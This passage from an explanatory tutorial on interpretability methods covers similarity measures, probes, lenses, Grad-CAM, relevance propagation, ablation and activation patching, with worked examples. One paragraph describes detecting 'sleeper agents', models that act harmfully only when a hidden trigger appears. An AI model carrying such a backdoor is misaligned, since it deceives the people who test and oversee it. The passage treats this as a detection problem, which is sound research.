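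$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\big(1\cdot 2 + (-1)(-2) + 0\cdot 0\big)^2}{(1+1+0)(4+4+0)} = \frac{16}{16} = 1$$

The second unit doubles every response but arranges the inputs in the same way. If its responses are (1, 1, −2) instead, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\big(1\cdot 1 + (-1)\cdot 1 + 0\cdot(-2)\big)^2}{(1+1+0)(1+1+4)} = \frac{0}{12} = 0$$

The first unit puts the first two inputs at opposite ends, while the second treats them as identical.

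For larger layers, the formula in effect compares two tables of similarities between inputs, one for each layer. The layers can therefore have different numbers of units, and their units don't have to be matched up. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score. Ignoring rotation suits the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special meaning.

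Some older measures are also unaffected by stretching of individual directions. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such measures can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. They tested several measures on ten small image networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA picked out that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best of the older measures based on canonical correlation. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well and CKA was not clearly better.

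Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to find wasted layers. In a network eight times as deep as their basic design, more than half the layers were very similar to the last one. To check this, they trained a separate simple classifier on each layer's activations, and the classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

CKA gives more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, so one extreme input can determine the score. The lists (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) scored 0. If both units respond to a fourth input with 100, CKA rises to 0.999 after the new means are subtracted, although the responses to the first three inputs differ as much as before. An extreme input can also lower the score. The lists (1, −1, 0, 100) and (1, −1, 0, 0) match on three inputs out of four but score 0.0003. One variant, CKNNA, as *RL's Razor* (2025) defines it, counts only pairs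 of inputs that are near neighbours in both layers. It wouldn't help in the first case, because the outlier still shifts the means, and the score with two neighbours per input is about 0.998. A better check is to remove the most extreme inputs and calculate CKA again.

Using too few inputs also inflates the score. Two unrelated layers of 1,000 units each, whose activations are all independent random numbers, have a CKA of about 0.91 on 100 inputs. With so many random units, every pair of inputs is about equally dissimilar in both layers, and this raises the score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this kind of bias, and an unbiased version of CKA exists. Researchers can also shuffle the inputs in one table and see how high the score remains.

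Comparisons between different kinds of network are harder to judge. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that CKA scores grouped recurrent networks by architecture, even when the networks had learned the same task. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) takes this as a sign that CKA is too sensitive to architecture and can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types. But an older measure gave similar groupings, so the networks may really have represented the task differently. *Deconstructing deep active inference* therefore interprets only how the scores vary, not how high they are, when the layers are of different types.

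## How can a layer's contents be read as labels or words?

CKA can show that two layers arrange inputs in similar ways, but not what either layer represents. To find that out, researchers can use a probe or a lens. A probe tests whether a layer's activations predict a label the researcher has chosen, such as "verb". A lens turns a language model's activations into a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to guess beforehand what the layer might contain.

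### One classifier per layer

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016. The researcher leaves the trained network unchanged, runs labelled examples through it and records the activations $h_\ell$ at every layer. For each layer, a separate small classifier learns to predict the label from those activations alone:

$$\hat y = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

The researcher then tests each classifier on new examples and plots accuracy against layer depth. Kornblith and colleagues used such a curve to confirm what they had inferred from CKA about wasted layers.

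When a linear probe's accuracy rises through the layers of an image classifier like Tiny VGG, the answer is becoming easier for a linear classifier to find. The network isn't gaining information, because each layer works only from the previous layer's activations and can't recover anything they have lost. For example, a linear probe can't separate the cluster of blue dots from the ring of orange ones around it using the coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the next layer computes $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the squared distance from the centre, a single threshold is enough. Both layers contain the answer, so a probe's failure on the first one doesn't prove that the information is missing. In a transformer, accuracy at one token position can also rise because attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

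### Control tasks

A probe with hidden layers of its own could find the ring without any help from the network. This makes its success harder to interpret, since the probe may have done the work itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. In their version for parts of speech, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "run" might always be category 17 and "table" always category 4. The network can't have learned these categories, and a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

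$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a large probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, while a linear one gets 96% and 71%. The large probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe. The linear probe's result is better evidence that the layer represents parts of speech.

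The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of the language model ELMo identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

### Information that a network doesn't use

Even a selective probe can detect something that has no effect on the output. For example, a layer might have two activations, $(h_1, h_2)$, where $h_2$ is 1 for indoor photographs and 0 for outdoor ones. A probe can use $h_2$ to recognise indoor photographs perfectly, but if all the next layer's weights for $h_2$ are zero, changing $h_2$ can't alter the output. Real networks may similarly contain information left over from earlier processing, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A probe may also rely on something merely correlated with the label, as word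 frequency is with part of speech.

Amnesic probing is one way to check. It removes the direction $w$ that the probe relies on and tests whether the network then performs worse:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, this gives $(3, 0)$. A drop in performance suggests that the network used the information, although the removal may have damaged something else too. If performance doesn't change, the network may still use the information, because it can keep a second copy in another direction. Activation patching also tests whether the network uses the information, but it replaces the information instead of deleting it.

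For detecting bad behaviour, it can be enough that a layer contains the relevant information, even if nobody knows how the model produces the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a detector that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models that behave badly only when a trigger appears in the prompt. They averaged a model's activations for short exchanges in which the assistant said it was doing something dangerous, did the same for exchanges in which it said it wasn't, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Activations for prompts with the trigger scored higher along this direction than those for normal prompts in more than 99% of comparisons, although no trigger had appeared in the example exchanges.

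### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist published in 2020, takes the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it were the model's final vector:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\, \operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The term norm is the rescaling the model usually applies before the unembedding. The result is the model's actual prediction after the last layer, and after any earlier layer it is what the model would predict if its computation stopped there. PatchLens fills its grid with these predicted words.

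An example with two numbers in the stream and three tokens in the vocabulary shows how this can go wrong. Leave out the rescaling, and let the rows of $W_U$ be (1, 0) for "Rome", (0, 1) for "Paris" and (−1, −1) for "the". If $h = (0, 2)$, the scores are 0, 2 and −2, so

$$p(\text{Paris}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{0} + e^{2} + e^{-2}} = \frac{7.39}{8.52} \approx 0.87$$

and the logit lens reads "Paris". But suppose the remaining layers swap the two coordinates. The final vector is then (2, 0), and the model says "Rome" with a probability of 0.87. The lens was wrong because it assumed that the middle layer used the same coordinates as the last one.

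Real models break this assumption to different degrees. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), earlier research found that activations become less similar as more layers separate them. That research also found that the logit lens favours some tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens, by Nora Belrose and colleagues, first applies a learned matrix and offset to the activation:

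$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\, \operatorname{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the example, the trained values would swap the coordinates and correctly give "Rome".

A tuned lens can match the model's final prediction without showing what the layer contributes to it. Consider a variant of the example in which the remaining layers keep the first coordinate and set the second to zero, and the two coordinates were always equal in the training texts. The tuned lens can then predict the output perfectly from either coordinate on those texts. If it learns to use the second, it will turn the activation (0, 2) into (2, 0) and predict "Rome", whereas the model would turn (0, 2) into (0, 0) and give all three tokens the same probability. The lens has the same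 weakness as a probe, because it has learned what usually accompanies "Rome" instead of what causes the model to predict it.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace the learned map with an average derivative:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{texts},\, s \ge t}\; \frac{\partial h_L^{(s)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}}$$

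Here $h_\ell^{(t)}$ is the activation at position $t$, and $h_L^{(s)}$ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The lens multiplies an activation by this average before the usual last steps:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\, \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Each derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian. Each of its entries is the rate at which one number in a final vector changes when one number in the layer's activation moves slightly. In the example with the swap, raising the second coordinate of $h$ by 0.1 raises the first coordinate of the final vector by 0.1, and vice versa, so

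$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J h = (2, 0)$$

and the Jacobian lens reads "Rome". In the example where the second coordinate has no effect, its column in $J$ contains only zeros. The lens then turns (0, 2) into (0, 0), as the model does, whatever the coordinates had in common in the training texts.

For a real model, backpropagation computes the derivatives on 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. The average includes later positions, so the lens also picks up words the model may output later. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate a general tendency to output a word from how one particular text uses it. Once $J_\ell$ is computed, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication.

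The middle of a transformer isn't linear, so an average derivative is only an approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the output. For other distributions, the two can differ. For example, the function $f(x) = x^3$ has the derivative $3x^2$. If $x$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the best slope are both 3. If $x$ is always either −1 or 1, the average derivative is still 3, but the best line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is only 1.

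Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian activations grew with a layer's distance from the output, which could explain why the lens works badly in early layers. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a nearby one, and others involve a few positions that influence, or draw on, much of the text. Averaging only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions improved the readouts.

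Their theory can't fully explain the lens's success. If the lens were useful because it approximates the best linear prediction, the tuned lens should be at least as useful, since its linear map is trained for prediction. But in tests by Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens was clearly worse at revealing the steps a model takes to reach its answer. The two lenses do have somewhat different targets, though, because the tuned lens predicts only the next token.

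### Steps that the model doesn't write down

For these tests, Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts in which a model has to infer a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one prompt, the unstated concept is the planet Mars and the answer is "red".

| Lens | What it applies before the unembedding | Top readings for the Mars prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Nothing | Meaningless fragments below about 58% of the model's depth, then "Mars" and "red" |
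| Tuned | A matrix and offset trained to match the final prediction | "red" from about 38% of depth onwards |
| Jacobian | The average derivative | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The Jacobian lens found the hidden concept most reliably in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was substantial in four sets and small in the other two, including the one with questions like this. The tuned lens came last, and found almost nothing when the prompt ended in a full stop or a line break. In early layers, the tuned lens's advantage at predicting the output came entirely from its offset, $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

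The Jacobian lens also showed intermediate results in arithmetic. While Claude Opus 4.5 calculated $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the lens's top reading at the last token was 21 in one layer, then 42 in a layer about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether editing what the lens had found would change the model's answer. Each token has a direction at a given layer, the matching row of $W_U J_\ell$. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they exchanged only the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar exchanges produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is much stronger evidence that the models use what the lens finds than a plausible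 list of words would be.

The directions can also serve as probes that need no labelled examples. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) used the average Jacobian to find the directions for words of doubt and words of certainty, then took the difference between the two groups' averages. They did this for four kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity and conflicting evidence, and scored every token of a model's written reasoning on each. On three models and four benchmarks, the scores predicted wrong answers better than established methods when combined with how spread out the model's output probabilities were. Pushing activations along the directions made the models hesitate even over simple questions.

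### What the Jacobian lens leaves out

In roughly the first third of a model, the lens's readings are noisy and mostly meaningless. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues put the informative band at about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Some readings in this band still make no sense, but the same words tend to stay near the top of the list over several neighbouring tokens, which would be unlikely if they were noise. After the band, the lens mostly shows the next token the model is about to produce.

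The lens can only show concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" appeared as the fragments "black" and "ext", so the reader has to guess the concept. For longer words, Gurnee and colleagues tried a template lens, which collects activations at points where the word is about to appear. It detected "blackmail" but sometimes showed the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B that covers more than 13,000 words and phrases, including "ice cream" and "New Zealand".

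A list of words also doesn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct thought or a confused one.

A model can also hold information that does not appear as a word in the lens's readings. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readings. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same passage. It apparently had the count in both cases, but in a form the lens could read only when the model had to state the count. Directions that the lens can label never explained more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

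A word can also appear in the readings without affecting the task. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whatever the task. Exchanging it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in. When it was asked about a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when continuing the passage. The Jacobian lens measures an activation's average effect over many texts, so it reduces the problem of decodable but unused information without removing it.

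### Outside reviews

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of the small part of the brain's information that is available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts their lens can read play a similar role in a language model, though they take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including two cognitive neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" but list important differences from the brain and ask for further experiments. Gurnee and colleagues then added some of these experiments.

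Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 token directions are active at a time, far more than the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the method inflates this number, since several tokens can describe one object or scene. In a later analysis, the readings contained only about six coherent ideas. A list of 25 words from the lens therefore does not necessarily represent 25 separate ideas.

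Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, contributed a review and a replication to the same collection. His group reproduced several of the findings on Qwen3.6-27B, using only 25 texts to compute the average. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that ten texts were enough to beat the other two lenses. Nanda considers the lens good for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and expects it to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. He rates it about as useful as sparse autoencoders and easier to apply.

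He also gives a reason for counting later tokens. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" immediately, before any question about them has appeared in the text. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token after "Jordan", so a lens based only on the next token may miss it, but the word may well appear later.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent researcher who described himself as a beginner tried the Jacobian lens on the two smallest versions of GPT-2 and got the opposite result. For 60 prompts, he checked how high each lens ranked the token that the model finally predicted. The Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens at none of 11 layers in the smaller model and at only one of 23 in the larger, and the two were nearly equal at that layer. He confirmed that his code reproduced the logit lens exactly when $J$ was the identity matrix,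 so a simple programming error seems unlikely.

Computing the average from 150 text sequences instead of the original 30 gave much the same result. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank for the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the logit lens usually ranked that token among the top few dozen.

The original paper already contains a partial reply. Gurnee and colleagues reported that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, even on Claude, and called this "a feature rather than a defect" because the lens is supposed to show intermediate steps. By this argument, the main GPT-2 test measured the wrong thing. The researcher also compared the lenses on tokens one to five places further ahead, and the Jacobian lens again did worse. That result is harder to dismiss because the lens also averages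 over later tokens.

Neither test looked for a hidden concept like Mars. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves the Jacobian lens less room to improve on it. GPT-2's small size alone may not explain the Jacobian lens's failure, because *The Jacobian lens* reports that the method found answers and intermediate concepts better than the logit lens in a model with only 0.8 billion weights. Both lenses found almost nothing on the two hardest sets of prompts, though. The logit lens is the better choice for seeing what GPT-2 is about to output. Whether the Jacobian lens can show hidden steps in a model as small as GPT-2 remains untested.

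### The R-lens

Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether early layers lack content that a model could put into words or whether their J-lens fails to read that content. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* presents evidence that the lens fails to read it. The R-lens uses the same procedure as the J-lens but changes how backpropagation handles some non-linear steps, where errors can build up over many layers.

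One of these steps is the function $\operatorname{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, which many recent models use instead of ReLU. Its derivative is

$$\sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big)$$

At $z = -2$, the function's value is −0.24 and its derivative is about −0.09. Multiplying the derivative by the input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The R-lens treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant, so it uses only the derivative's first term, 0.12, and multiplying this by −2 gives the function's value, −0.24. The R-lens also treats the divisor in each rescaling step as a constant and halves the credit where the model multiplies two values. Without the halving, each factor would get credit for the whole product, as happened with $x_1 x_2$ when the plain gradient was multiplied by the input.

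The R-lens often finds concepts in much earlier layers than the Jacobian lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, it found "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the Jacobian lens. At the misspelling "aganst", it found "against" in layer 4, while the Jacobian lens never did. The gains grew with model size and were largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. The smallest models of both types tested showed no gain.

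These readings could just reflect that "sushi" and "Japan" often occur together. To test whether the models used the hidden concept, the researchers removed its direction from the activations on 30 questions. Removing the R-lens's direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens's. This was also true when they removed the directions only in the first half of the layers, except in two smaller models. This suggests that some early layers contain usable concepts that the Jacobian lens misses, at least in larger models. The researchers didn't test Claude, so the first third of Sonnet 4.5 could still be different. The R-lens also no longer measures the true effect of a small change, so interpreting its readings depends more on tests like this one.

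Anyone can repeat the comparison, because *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matching pairs of the two lenses for eight models.

### Readouts over the course of training

*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) describes a web page that shows how logit-lens readings change during training, whereas all the readings above come from finished models. The page displays a grid with one row per layer and one column per token. Each cell contains the top word, coloured by its probability. A slider moves through saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and clicking a cell plots how its probabilities changed. For small models, all of this can run in the user's browser on any prompt.

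The main example is the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" in Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 38 checkpoints. At step 16 of training, the predictions are close to random. By step 512, common words such as "the" fill much of the grid. "Tokyo" first becomes the top prediction in the last layer at step 8,000. When training ends at step 143,000, the top words at the last position are "business" in layer 3, "capital" in layer 4 and "Tokyo" in layers 5 and 6.

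The curve for "Tokyo" fluctuates. The word ranks first at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints, and its probability falls to 3.0% at step 32,000 before ending at 8.2%. A researcher who looked at a single checkpoint could easily conclude that the model had never learned the fact, or had learned it permanently.

This curve is more trustworthy than most of the grid because it comes from the top row, where the logit lens gives the model's real output. The rise and fall of "Tokyo" therefore happened in the model's own predictions. The lower rows depend on the assumption that earlier layers use the final layer's coordinates. Okada and colleagues checked that the browser calculates the lens correctly, and rejected a common way of compressing the model because one version preserved the last layer's top word in only 52% of cells. But they point out that accurate calculation doesn't make the readings reliable.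 Their page also offers BLOOM and OPT, on which the logit lens reportedly fails, so a user could get a precise grid for either model without learning much about its middle layers.

A Jacobian lens might read those layers better, but it needs a new average for each checkpoint. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* covers 24 checkpoints of a larger model. But for most of them it provides only the Jacobian's effect on 32 random directions at one layer, which is enough to see how the map changes but not to read words from it. It provides the full matrices and the grids of words only for the finished model.

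## How is a layer's effect on the output measured?

A lens can find a readable word in a layer even if that word has no effect on the answer. Two other groups of methods measure effects directly. Attribution methods leave the network as it is and calculate how much each part of a layer contributed to a score. Interventions overwrite some activations and let the rest of the network run, so researchers can see what changes.

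### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a way to colour the regions of a photograph that support a particular class. It is easiest to derive from a network for which the answer is exact. Suppose the last convolutional layer has feature maps $A^k$ with $Z$ positions each, and the network scores class $c$ by averaging every map and adding up the averages with weights $w_k$:

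$$s_c = \sum_k w_k \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{i,j} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{i,j}\Big)$$

Changing the order of the sums splits the score into one term per position, and those terms form a heatmap. In this network, the gradient of the score is $w_k/Z$ everywhere in map $k$, so the gradients reveal the weights up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM extends this to convolutional networks whose gradients vary from position to position. It averages the gradient over each map, uses the average as the map's weight and keeps only positive totals:

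$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{i,j}}, \qquad L_{i,j} = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{i,j}\Big)$$

Suppose a network has one map that responds to dark liquid, with an average gradient of 0.5 for espresso, and one that responds to leaves, with an average of −0.25:

$$\operatorname{ReLU}\left(0.5\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} - 0.25\begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}\right) = \operatorname{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

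Only the top left corner supports espresso. Negative totals often belong to other objects in the picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues left out the ReLU, the error rate for locating the object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

Averaging the gradient over a map can hide the map's effect on the output. Tiny VGG has a separate final weight for each of its 1,690 positions, so the gradient can vary within a map. If it is +1 in the left half and −1 in the right half, the average is zero, and Grad-CAM gives no weight to a map that may have determined the output.

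Averaging also helps explain why the choice of layer matters. Tiny VGG's first maps are 62 positions wide and its last ones 13, so an early heatmap is much finer. But each value in the first maps depends on only 3 by 3 pixels, compared with 16 by 16 in the last. An early map might respond to edges, with an activation of 2 at both the rim of the cup and the edge of the table. Even if the gradient is 0.4 at the rim and 0 at the table, Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average, 0.2, and colours the two places equally. A late map that responds to cups has high values only at the cup. Selvaraju and colleagues found that, in two networks, heatmaps from shallower layers were progressively worse at locating a cat.

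A heatmap can cover the cat in a photograph even if the network based its output on something else. As a check, Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 photographs and measured how the class score changed. The correlation between these changes and Grad-CAM's heatmaps was 0.254, higher than for three earlier methods (0.168 to 0.220) but still weak.

The method did help the researchers find a real fault. A network trained to tell doctors from nurses seemed to rely on faces and hairstyles. In its training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added photographs of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, its accuracy on more balanced photographs rose from 82% to 90%. The retraining is better evidence of the fault than the heatmap, which could show that the face mattered but not which aspect of it.

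### Dividing up the class score

Grad-CAM's values don't generally add up to the class score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, is designed so that they do. In a linear model, input $i$ contributes its weight times its value, $w_i x_i$. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes LRP as a generalisation of this to deep networks. It starts with the class score $f(x)$, divides it among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units below. As *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, the shares in every layer must add up to the score:

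$$\sum_i R_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_j R_j^{(\ell+1)} = f(x)$$

A researcher who wants attributions for a particular layer can stop there. The basic rule shares out relevance in proportion to what each unit sent forward, $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$:

$$R_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j^{(\ell+1)}$$

If a unit with a relevance of 3 received inputs of 4 and 2 from two other units, those units get relevances of 2 and 1. The rule becomes unstable when inputs nearly cancel. With inputs of 4 and −3.99, a relevance of 1 is split into 400 and −399. A common remedy adds a constant $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator, which is the sum of the inputs. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses $\varepsilon = 1$ for its network's final layer. In the example, this gives 3.96 and −3.95, which are reasonable but add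 up to only 0.01, so 99% of the relevance is lost.

Conservation also doesn't determine how to share the relevance, since giving the full relevance of 3 to one unit and none to the other would conserve it too. The heatmap therefore depends on which rule the researcher picks, and the same paper uses a different rule for its convolutional layers.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend integrated gradients to hidden units. The input again moves from a baseline to its real value as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Each hidden activation $y$ changes along the way, and the unit's conductance adds up the effect of those changes on the output $F$:

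$$\text{conductance}(y) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

If the whole computation passes through the layer, the conductances of its units add up to the total change in output. Take an input that goes from 0 to 2, two hidden units $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = x^2$, and the output $F = y_1 y_2$, which rises from 0 to 8:

$$y_1:\ \int_0^1 4\alpha^2 \cdot 2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{8}{3}, \qquad y_2:\ \int_0^1 2\alpha \cdot 8\alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{16}{3}$$

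Moving the hidden activations in a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 4) would give 4 and 4 instead. Conductance follows the curved path that the inputs produce. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved that conductance equals integrated gradients along such a path in the hidden layer, which made it much easier to compute.

*Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) gives the intuition that a neuron is unimportant if its activation changes while the output stays the same. This isn't always true of single neurons. If the output is $F = y_1 - y_2$ and both activations rise together from 0 to 2, the output never changes, but the neurons' conductances are 2 and −2.

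### Ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues checked conductance partly by ablation, which is overwriting an activation to remove its contribution. Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation with its value for another input.

These replacements can give very different results. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 for a true statement and 1 for a matching false one. Its average activation is 4, and each point of activation adds 2 to the score for "true".

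| Replacement | New activation | Fall in score | Remaining signal, $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Value for the false statement | 1 | 8 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | 10 | −1.5 |

The last column uses a scale from *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) that measures how much of the difference between the two statements remains. If $m$ is the midpoint, $a$ the original activation and $v$ the new one, then $\lambda = (v-m)/(a-m)$. Here mean ablation leaves half the signal in place, while zero ablation more than reverses it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

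### Activation patching

Ablating an activation in "The Colosseum is in" could remove the fact that the text is English as well as the identity of the landmark. Activation patching can isolate one of these by using two prompts that differ only in that respect. It takes three runs:

1. Run the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the target prompt and record its output.
3. Run the target prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one.

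In the Colosseum example from Lincroft and colleagues, the source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the target prompt replaces "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, ending in "um". Replacing the layer-20 activation at "um" with the one from "Tower" changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third at that cell. Because the prompt ends with "is in the city of", the later layers could still produce a city rather than a country.

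Researchers usually measure more than whether the answer changed. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Dividing the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs gives a normalised effect. Suppose the difference is −3 in the target run, +3 in the source run and +1.5 after patching:

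$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{target}}{\text{source} - \text{target}} = \frac{1.5-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the difference, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's difference. With these numbers, "Paris" overtakes "Rome" at 0.5.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damage to the model can also raise this score. If the target run gives "Paris" a logit of 10 and "Rome" 13, a patch that reduces both to 5 has an effect of 0.5 without making "Paris" any more likely than other cities. They suggest checking the individual logits too. Probabilities have a different weakness, since adding 2 to a logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

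The Colosseum patch shows that the activation was sufficient to change the answer in this context. It doesn't show that information about the landmark exists only there. If either of two components can supply "Paris", patching one is enough, and we learn nothing about the other. The same information may also pass through layers 19, 20 and 21 at the same position, so patching any of them might work. One patch also doesn't show that layer 20 matters for other landmarks, let alone for other kinds of fact.

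A patch with no effect also does not prove that a component is unimportant, because if the model needs two components together, restoring either one alone does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in the opposite direction as well, from a prompt with the wrong answer into one with the right answer. This tests which activations are necessary, so it would find both components here, but it would miss two components when either is enough on its own.

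### When later layers compensate

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested how a language model with seven billion weights responds when an attention layer loses its normal output. They replaced that output with values from other prompts and measured each later layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Late feedforward layers, which normally lowered the top answer's score, lowered it less.

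Across 1,209 factual prompts, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model. If such a layer directly adds 2 to an answer's score, removing it lowers the final score by about 0.6. A researcher who measures only the final score would underestimate what the layer does in the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the effect is usually still visible because the compensation is incomplete.

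It is tempting to think of the later layers as backups that switch on in an emergency. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they do the same thing all the time. In their account, a later component's contribution $E$ changes in a straight line with the signal from the earlier one:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

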